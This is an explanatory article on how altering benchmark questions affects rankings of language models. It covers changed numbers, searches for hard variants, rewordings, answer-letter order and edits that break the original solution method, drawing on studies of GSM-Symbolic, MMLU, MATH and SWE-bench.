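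### When nearly every answer is right

GPT-4o already averaged 94.9% on GSM-Symbolic in 2024. Cheng and colleagues tested 16 models of the GPT-5 generation on their GSM8K variants, and the models averaged about 95%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a re-test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, describes the benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to 100% to show further progress.

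Suppose two models have true scores of 99% and 98%, and each answers one variant of each of 100 templates. The better model makes half as many mistakes, but the expected numbers of mistakes are only one and two. If the mistakes occur at random, the better model finishes ahead 61% of the time, ties 21% of the time and finishes behind 18% of the time. The same ratio of mistakes is easy to detect at lower scores. Models with true scores of 80% and 60% would finish in the right order in more than 99% of tests.

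Ten variants of each template would reduce the chance of ranking the two models in the wrong order to about 3%, but only if mistakes were independent. A model that misreads one template may fail all ten variants and lose a full point, which is the whole gap between the two models.

Faulty templates also matter more when scores are close to 100%, for the same reason. In VAR-MATH's lottery question, a model that took the altered set of numbers literally lost credit for a correct answer. One such template in a hundred makes little difference among models scattered between 60% and 90%, but it can decide first place among models at 98% or 99%. Four large models tied at 100% on the original AMC23 questions, so there was no ranking among them to test.

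### Searching a template for hard values

A template may allow millions of variants, and a random sample will mostly contain ones a strong model can solve. In *LPDS* ("logic-preserving difficulty scaling"), Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) searched 100 GSM-Symbolic templates for the variants that were hardest for each model. They tested seven open models from 2024: three sizes of Llama, three of Qwen2.5, and Phi-4.

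They measured difficulty from the model's own response. While a model writes, its internal state at each step is a list of several thousand numbers. The team averaged these lists over the whole response, using a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They did this for up to 200 variants that the model had solved, and calculated the mean μ of the results and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the numbers spread and vary together. If a new response has the average h, the difficulty of its question is

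(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

This is a form of the *Mahalanobis distance*. With a single number instead of thousands, it would be the square of the number of standard deviations from the mean. A large value means that the model's working differs a lot from its working on the variants it solved.

The measure predicts failure fairly well. When Llama 8B failed one variant of a template and solved another, the failed variant had the larger distance 80% of the time. Perplexity, a common measure of how improbable a text is under a model, did no better than guessing. A much simpler measure, the number of words and symbols that must change to turn the response into the nearest correct one, identified the failed variant 78% of the time.

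The search starts from one variant and repeats five steps.

1. Change one variable at a time, keep the results that satisfy the template's conditions, and add some random variants.
2. Score all these candidates cheaply, by comparing the words of each question with those of questions the model has solved.
3. Pick 16 candidates for each current variant. About 60% are the highest scorers and the rest are random, because the cheap score is only slightly better than guessing.
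4. Have the model answer them, and calculate the distances.
5. Keep the 16 variants with the largest distances for the next round.

Fifteen rounds cover up to 3,840 variants of each template. For comparison, the team drew the same number at random.

Random values lowered Llama 3B's accuracy by 9.7% from its level on the originals, and the search lowered it by 17.6%. Qwen 72B's accuracy fell by 2.2% with random values and 9.0% with the search. The search lowered Llama 70B's accuracy by only 2.3%. The search figures cover every variant it tried, including those from its easy early rounds. The models' median accuracy on the last 16 variants was 0%.

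Mondorf and colleagues do not compare rankings, but their figures show a change in the ranking near the top. The table gives accuracy for four of the models. The scores under search are the paper's robustness scores, which average accuracy over 20 equal groups of variants, ordered from easiest to hardest. For the three large models, the scores on the original questions are estimates, made by adding the published drop to the score under search. The financial questions come from FinChain, a separate set of templates with no original questions.

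| Model | GSM8K originals | GSM-Symbolic, searched | FinChain, searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | about 97% | 86% | 82% |
| Qwen 72B | about 95% | 86% | 81% |
| Llama 70B | about 92% | 90% | 78% |
| Llama 8B | 86% | 71% | 54% |

Llama 70B moves from third of the four to first. Its accuracy fell by nearly ten points less than Qwen 32B's, too large a difference to be luck on 100 original questions. Memorised answers are not a good explanation either, because a model relying on them would also lose accuracy on random values, and Qwen 72B lost little there. A weaker search for Llama's failures doesn't explain the result, since the distance predicted those failures better than it did either large Qwen model's. But Llama 70B is behind both large Qwen models on the financial questions, so its advantage seems to be specific to the grade-school templates.

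When a search picks the hardest variants for each model, the resulting ranking also compares models on different questions. Some of these variants differ in more than their numbers. In one template, a girl writes out an alphabet several times. Two of the easier variants for Qwen 7B state the number of letters, 28 for the Arabic script and 24 for the Korean one. The hard variant mentions only "the alphabet", so the solver has to know that it has 26 letters. The correct answer was 494, but Qwen 7B answered 1,014. A search for unusual responses is also likely to find badly worded questions, so researchers should read the variants it finds before ranking models on them.

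The method needs access to a model's internal states, which rules out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. A version based on the wording of responses would avoid this problem, but nobody has yet used it to rank the leading models of 2026.

### Average and worst-case rankings

A worst-case score counts only the variant of each template that the model handles worst. It is the limiting case of the all-variants score, so it can also reverse the order that the average score gives.

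If a template counts as solved only when the model solves every variant, random mistakes lower the score more as the number of variants grows. Suppose a model solves 95% of the variants of every template, failing at random. With three variants per template, it would solve all of them on 86% of the templates; with fifteen, on 46%; and with thousands, on almost none. With three or more variants, it would score lower than a model that always solves the same 90% of the templates.

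A worst-case ranking therefore depends on how thoroughly the tester has searched for hard variants. A thorough enough search also brings every model's score down to zero, and a tie at zero is as unhelpful as a tie near 100%. Accuracy on the hardest 5% of the searched variants is a reasonable compromise. In Mondorf and colleagues' study, it was 42% for Llama 70B, 18% for Qwen 7B and 11% for Llama 8B, which separates the models clearly.

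The average is the right basis for choosing a model to help pupils with homework. Nobody picks the numbers in homework questions to make the model fail, and one wrong answer does about as much harm as another. The worst case matters more for a program that processes insurance claims without supervision, because a dishonest claimant could try different amounts until one produced an overpayment. It also matters to an engineer who has to guarantee a calculation over a range of inputs.

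A model's average score over random variants is a better test of whether a leaderboard rewarded familiarity with the original questions than its score on variants chosen to be hard. Searching for hard variants makes the questions harder as well as unfamiliar, and a model can fall in the ranking for either reason.

Developers can also train models to do better in a worst-case ranking. Mondorf and colleagues trained Llama 8B on the hardest third of a sample of the variants it had failed. Its accuracy on other variants found by search from the same templates rose from 69% to 83%, while its accuracy on the original questions stayed at 86%.

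### One puzzle about Alice's brother

A single template can produce much wider swings than a benchmark average. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a family puzzle called "Alice in Wonderland". Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The most common mistake is to answer M.

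Each model answered four variants of the question at least 30 times. An early version of GPT-4 almost always solved the variant with four brothers and one sister, but almost never the one with four sisters and one brother. Averaged over the four variants, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models were well below 40%, and many never answered correctly.

The team asked easier questions about the same siblings, such as how many girls there are in total, to check that the models could handle family relationships and addition. The models did well on these, and the swings mostly disappeared.

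Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the swings to the changed numbers. But the word order also changes, since two of the four variants mention the sisters first and the other two mention the brothers first. A harder puzzle, about circles of colleagues, isolates the effect of numbers better because only one number varies. OpenAI's o1-preview solved one variant of this puzzle less than 60% of the time and another more than 80%, so numbers alone can make a difference, though a smaller one than for GPT-4.

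The team also compared eight reasoning models' scores on the 2024 AIME with their scores on a version of the puzzle about friends instead of siblings.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Rank | Friends puzzle | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 1 | 58.8% | 2 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 2 | 0.3% | 8 |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 70.0% | 3 | 53.7% | 3 |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69.0% | 4 | 7.0% | 7 |
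| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 5 | 69.8% | 1 |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 6 | 52.9% | 4 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 7 | 10.7% | 6 |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-8B | 41.7% | 8 | 15.0% | 5 |

The two rankings are almost unrelated. Spearman's rho is 0.10, and 13 of the 28 pairs of models change order. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that standard benchmarks fail to detect serious weaknesses. The table does show that a high AIME score does not guarantee that a model can solve a much simpler problem.

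The result on the friends puzzle is weak evidence that the AIME ranking is wrong, however, because the puzzle is only one template. If templates differ as much as in the earlier example, a score based on one of them has a template error of 33 points. If the puzzle were one of 100 templates in a benchmark, the gap between the best and worst models on it would amount to 0.7 points of the overall score. Nezhurina and colleagues describe the lack of variety in their problems as a key limitation.

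A result is more convincing when it holds across several puzzles. OpenAI had reported that o1-mini beat o1-preview on the AIME, but o1-preview did better on every version of the puzzle. Even this order may not hold for other questions, since o1-mini scored 1.8 points higher on GSM-Symbolic's variants. The team also could not rule out that o1-preview had seen the published puzzles in training.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also shows signs of having seen variants of the original puzzle. It came out a month after the puzzle and solved nearly every variant, but did badly on a closely related puzzle that was not yet public. Training Llama 8B on variants of the original produced the same pattern. A ranking based on the original puzzle would have placed both models too high.

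### Added clauses that may not be irrelevant

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added to each question a clause that was meant to be irrelevant, and GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. A fall that large would bring strong models well below a perfect score and make them easier to rank, provided the questions still had clear answers.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tests whether they did. The original questions with added clauses were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 1,000 variants, ten from each template, and 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant and accepted only 117. In one accepted clause, there is a discount on orders of 50 or more, which doesn't apply to the quantity in the question. In a rejected one, three of a player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could easily change the total.

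With all 945 clauses, scores fell about as far as they had in 2024. With only the accepted clauses, scores fell by zero to two points, and no fall was statistically significant. The result was the same when Claude Opus 4.6 judged the clauses, although it accepted 36% of them and the two judges often disagreed. Much of the original fall therefore probably came from models making reasonable use of information that the question writer had meant them to ignore.

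A weakness of the audit is that other language models can probably ignore a clause that one language model recognises as irrelevant. Human judges would be a better check. With 117 questions, the re-test could miss a real fall of three or four points, but it rules out a fall of thirty. Ranking models on the unaudited questions would partly measure how they guess what the writer wanted, while scores on the audited questions are again close to perfect.

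Clearly irrelevant text may still separate weaker models. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) built 4,473 tests from GSM-Symbolic's 100 original questions. Six of the seven types of change kept the numbers and the answer the same, and automatic checks screened out added sentences that mattered to the problem. GPT-4o mini failed on kinds of added context that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled well. All four models tested did badly when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, so that change does not necessarily help to rank them.

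### Replacing the questions

MathArena, a public evaluation site run mainly by researchers at ETH Zurich, has responded to near-perfect scores by moving to harder mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how the site retired its competition questions and now draws three sets of problems from recent research papers. In the first set, the model must give a final answer. In the second, it is told to prove a false claim, to test whether it objects. In the third, it must write a proof that a computer can check. Language models extract the questions for the first two sets, and people review them.

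The gaps between models are wide again. In the fall of 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol led with an expected score of 80.6% on the current questions, while the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 54%. GPT-5, the leading model a year earlier, would have scored a little under 20%. But the final-answer set has 157 current questions, so by Wang's rule of thumb, two models near 80% must be more than six points apart on it for their order to be reliable.

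To guard against contamination, the site regularly replaces old questions with new ones instead of changing the numbers. Dekoninck and colleagues compared each model's results on editions from before and after its release, and found them almost always very consistent. If memorised questions were inflating some models' scores, those models should have done worse on the later editions.

The new questions share a problem with PutnamGAP, where o3 wrote the variants and was also one of the models tested. GPT-6.1 Sol helped select the false claims for the September and October editions, and it leads the overall ranking. Its choices could have favored it or related models, though the effect may be small because it worked from the source papers and people checked what it chose.

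Models also quickly come close to a perfect score on harder questions. In August 2026 the team had to change how it selects problems because models were improving so fast, and it now prefers problems that were open until they were solved in the source paper.

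## Changes of wording, answer format or solution method

The best-known reports of unstable leaderboards come from multiple-choice tests, where researchers left the questions unchanged but varied the order of the answers, the letters beside them or the method of scoring.

### Answer letters on MMLU

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, tested 11 open models, now several generations old, on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions with four options each. Testers usually count the letter (A, B, C or D) to which a model gives the highest probability as its answer, instead of having it write one out. A model that tends to favor one letter therefore scores higher when that letter is right more often.

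To measure this tendency, the team moved the right answer to the same position in every question. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Usual order | Rank | Answer always A | Rank | Answer always B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 73.4% | 1 | 66.2% | 2 | 75.2% | 1 |
| Llama2-70B-chat | 61.1% | 4 | 41.8% | 8 | 62.2% | 5 |
| Llama2-7B-chat | 46.4% | 10 | 30.8% | 11 | 69.4% | 2 |
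| Llama2-7B | 41.8% | 11 | 66.4% | 1 | 30.4% | 11 |

The abstract says that models moved by up to eight places, which matches Llama2-7B-chat's rise when the answer was always B. When it was always A, Llama2-7B rose ten places, from last to first. Kendall's tau with the usual ranking was 0.46 for A and 0.53 for B. (The paper describes its statistic as running from 0 to 1, but the printed values match ordinary tau.)

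Chance can't explain changes this large, because a score on 14,042 questions has a standard error of only 0.4 points. But nobody would base a leaderboard on a test where the correct answer is always A, since a program that always picked A would score 100%.

Some more realistic changes also reordered the models. Replacing the option letters with other symbols gave a tau of 0.69 with one set of symbols and 0.73 with another. Yi-6B fell from third place to seventh or eighth when the symbols were rare, and also under a scoring method that compares the probability of each answer's text without showing the model the options. Small changes to the prompt, such as leaving out the subject's name, barely changed the ranking, with a tau above 0.9.

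The team also shuffled the answers at random, but only in three subjects with 300 questions in total. Tau was 0.56, so 12 of the 55 pairs of models changed order. This result is much weaker evidence. Most of the models scored between 30% and 42% in the usual order, and guessing would give 25%. By Wang's rule of thumb, the difference between two of these models has a standard error of nearly three points. If shuffling changed scores as much as a new set of 300 questions would, luck alone would reverse eight or nine pairs.

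GSM8K, MATH and the AIME ask for a written answer, so a preference for certain letters can't affect their rankings.

### Synonyms and rearranged sentences

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) changed the questions' wording instead. They tested 23 models, from a Gemma model with 270 million parameters to GPT-5 mini and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion. Besides MMLU, they used AMEGA, which has 135 open questions about medical cases and a maximum score of 50, and 1,000 questions from SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a Wikipedia passage. A language model rewrote each question twice, once with synonyms and once with changes to sentence structure, such as turning active verbs into passive ones.

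| Benchmark | Synonyms: average score drop | Tau | Rearranged: average score drop | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.7 points | 0.98 | 1.6 points | 0.99 |
| SQuAD | 3.4 points | 0.93 | 2.7 points | 0.87 |
| AMEGA | 1.3 out of 50 | 0.89 | 0.5 out of 50 | 0.87 |

The ranking was most stable on MMLU, even though synonyms lowered scores there by far the most. Part of that drop probably comes from bad synonyms. For example, the right answer to one MMLU question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his best-known theory. The new version calls it "Ladder of necessities", so every model that knows the theory's name loses some of its advantage.

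Kostić and colleagues conclude that leaderboards for complex tasks are brittle. A simpler explanation for the rank changes is that SQuAD and AMEGA have far fewer questions than MMLU and that the models' scores on them are closer together. On AMEGA, 13 of the 23 models scored between 34.1 and 38.1. The paper's example of an unstable rank on SQuAD is GPT-4.1 Nano, which fell from 8th to 12th when synonyms were substituted. Those ranks match the scores for semantic similarity, which give partial credit for answers close in meaning, and the models that finished 8th to 12th on that measure were within half a point of each other.

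SQuAD answers can also be scored by exact match, which makes it easier to estimate how much scores vary by chance. In a calculation from the published exact-match scores, ten of the 253 pairs of models change order when synonyms replace the original words. None of those pairs was more than 1.4 points apart on the original wording, and 1.4 points is about one standard error for 1,000 questions. These reversals are therefore not evidence that any model depended on the original wording.

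The paper gives confidence intervals for tau and checks whether they stay above 0.8 or 0.9, but it doesn't estimate the tau that chance alone would produce. Results from two other benchmarks, neither of which reworded its questions, suggest that it could be about as low as the values here. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) repeatedly ranked its top ten models on a random half of its 899 questions, and tau with the full ranking averaged 0.89. *AgentVidBench* (2026), a test of questions about videos, resampled its questions and reports a tau of 0.83.

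### Rephrased questions and instructions

In *Position* (first released in September 2025), Jo and Wilson (2026) found some clearer reversals among small models. They argue that a benchmark score means little without an explicit theory of the ability it measures. They tested seven models with one to seven billion parameters on eight tasks, such as spotting sarcasm or choosing the longer of two words. Each question appeared in its original form and in 20 rephrasings, mostly of the instructions. Average scores on the original and rephrased questions differed by up to 15 points, with some models scoring higher on the originals and others on the rephrasings.

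Rephrasing the instructions changed the ranking on a task with 146 yes-or-no questions about causes and intentions. In one question, a player hopes to roll a six and does, and the model must say whether people would call the roll intentional. With the original instructions, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 7-billion one, and a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model beat the 4-billion one. With the rephrased instructions, the larger model won in both cases.

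One would expect that order, which makes the rephrased ranking more believable. But the standard error of a difference between two models on 146 questions is about four points, and the two reversals are examples from eight tasks with 21 pairs of models each. Jo and Wilson show error bars for the scores but don't test whether any reversal is larger than chance would produce.

Rewording has also produced some very large score drops on GSM8K. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, rewrote 500 questions from each of three benchmarks in many ways, including as polite requests, stories about chefs and lists of smaller questions. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the original GSM8K questions, but it solved both the original and every rewording for only 38.2% of them. Even rare random mistakes lower this all-variants score a lot, because the study used about 20 rewordings per question across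 the three benchmarks.

The eight models' order changed much less. Spearman's rho between the original score and this strict score, calculated from the published table, is 0.91 on GSM8K, 0.88 on MMLU and 0.99 on hard MATH problems. One reason is that the models largely agreed on which kinds of rewording were hard. Some of those rewordings may be faulty, since only language models checked them. In the paper's example, the task is to find the total thickness of four books, given the thickness of each. Phi-4 failed a rewording that, in the shortened form the paper prints, is a string of questions with no thicknesses. It replied that it had too little information.

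### Edits that break the solution method

New numbers, synonyms and rephrasings don't change the method needed to solve a problem. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when the original method stops working. Doctoral students wrote two edited versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, changing as little as possible. The original method still works on the first version, which usually has different numbers, but fails on the second.

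In one original problem, three of ten people sitting around a table are chosen at random to give presentations, and the solver must find the probability that the three were in consecutive seats. Ten of the 120 possible groups of three are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. With twelve people, the same method would give 12/220. In the method-breaking edit, the three speak in a set order, and the solver must find the probability that the first sat next to the second and the second next to the third. The second speaker must now also be in the middle, which happens in a third of the cases where the three sit consecutively, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this version in only half of 20 attempts, and 30% of its mistakes came from treating the edited problem as the original.

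The table compares each edit with the originals for the 18 models tested, using figures calculated from the published scores.

| Edit | Average score drop | Pairs that flip (of 153) | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method works | 2.5 points | 6 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Old method fails | 19.9 points | 9 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

Changing the problems so that the original solution method no longer worked lowered scores eight times as much but reversed the order of only three more pairs of models. The resulting tau is the same as for Putnam problems with new parameters. OpenAI's o1-mini fell from 94.3% to 78.5% and still ranked first. Huang and colleagues read 20 of its errors and judged that 40% came from memorised methods or conditions. A model can therefore rely on a familiar method and keep its rank if its rivals' scores fall as much.

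All six pairs of models that swapped order after the first edit also swapped after the second, and the top twelve places are identical on the two edited sets. The two edited rankings agree with each other (tau 0.96) better than either agrees with the original ranking. Luck on the original questions could explain this, because both comparisons use the same original scores and five of the six pairs were less than two points apart on those questions. Familiarity with the original questions could also explain it.

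There is good evidence of familiarity with the original problems. Of the 279 problems, 164 come from MATH's training set, which developers are free to use, and 115 come from its test set. The first edit lowered the average score by 4.2 points on the training problems but by only 0.1 on the test problems. MetaMath, a small model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the original training problems and 7.3% of their edited versions, while its score on the test problems rose from 5.2% to 7.8%. NuminaMath, another specialised model, led Claude 3 Opus by 12 points on the original training problems but trailed it by 13 on the original test problems.

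The training problems account for much of the reordering. When models are ranked on only the original test problems, four of the nine pairs that switched order after the second edit are already in their new order, and a fifth is tied. Ordinary leaderboards use only the test set, so they would avoid this distortion unless a developer had also trained on the test problems.

### Rewritten code

The order of the models also held up in a study of code agents, language models that find and fix software faults by running commands. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote the surrounding code without changing what it did, by renaming variables, swapping the branches of if-statements and adding code that never runs. They checked the results with the projects' own tests. They ran four models (Qwen 3.6-27B,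 MiniMax M2.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5), each in two agent programs, on 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from the newer SWE-bench Pro. Each agent made 20 attempts at every original task and one at each of 20 rewritten versions.

Success rates fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark, by up to 6.7 percentage points. Six of those falls were statistically significant. The models kept the same order in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, MiniMax and Qwen, which had been 0.2 points apart on the original code, swapped places. Chance easily explains one swap among 24 pairs.

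Each comparison included only four models, so the rankings had little room to change. The team had also chosen tasks that Opus could solve, which raises its score on the original code and may help keep its rank unchanged.

Mahmud and colleagues put more weight on a different ranking, which orders the models by how little their scores dropped and which changed a lot between the two agent programs. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points in one program, the least of the four models, and 5.2 in the other, the most. But the standard error of the difference between those two losses could be as large as three points, so part of the change in ranking may be noise. A ranking by score drop is generally less reliable than a ranking by score, because the drops are small and close together.

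### Wide gaps and unequal changes

These studies disagree partly because the models' scores are more spread out in some studies than in others. The ranking also depends on how much a change's effect varies from model to model. The table compares the two as ranges (highest value minus lowest), using published scores.

| Change | Range of original scores | Range of score drops | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
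| Synonyms, MMLU | 72.8 points | 10.5 points | 0.98 |
| Synonyms, SQuAD (exact match) | 66.2 points | 4.9 points | 0.92 |
| MATH edit, old method works | 81.4 points | 18.6 points | 0.92 |
| MATH edit, old method fails | 81.4 points | 26.2 points | 0.88 |
| Answer always A, MMLU | 31.6 points | 43.9 points | 0.46 |

Closely spaced scores explain the SQuAD result. The models' scores changed by nearly equal amounts, but 12 of the 23 models started within ten points of each other, and a single very weak model accounts for much of the range in scores. Close spacing doesn't explain the largest reordering on MMLU, where moving the answers raised one model's score by 25 points and lowered another's by 19. Those models would have changed places even if their original scores had been well apart.

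In their effect on rankings, new names and numbers are closer to the synonyms than to the answer letters. On GSM-Symbolic, the largest and smallest score drops among the 20 models were 13 points apart, but tau was 0.94. This is probably because the new values differ from question to question, so some will be harder for a model and others easier, and much of the effect averages out. A change of answer format affects every question in the same way, so if a model handles the new format badly, adding more questions won't average that out.
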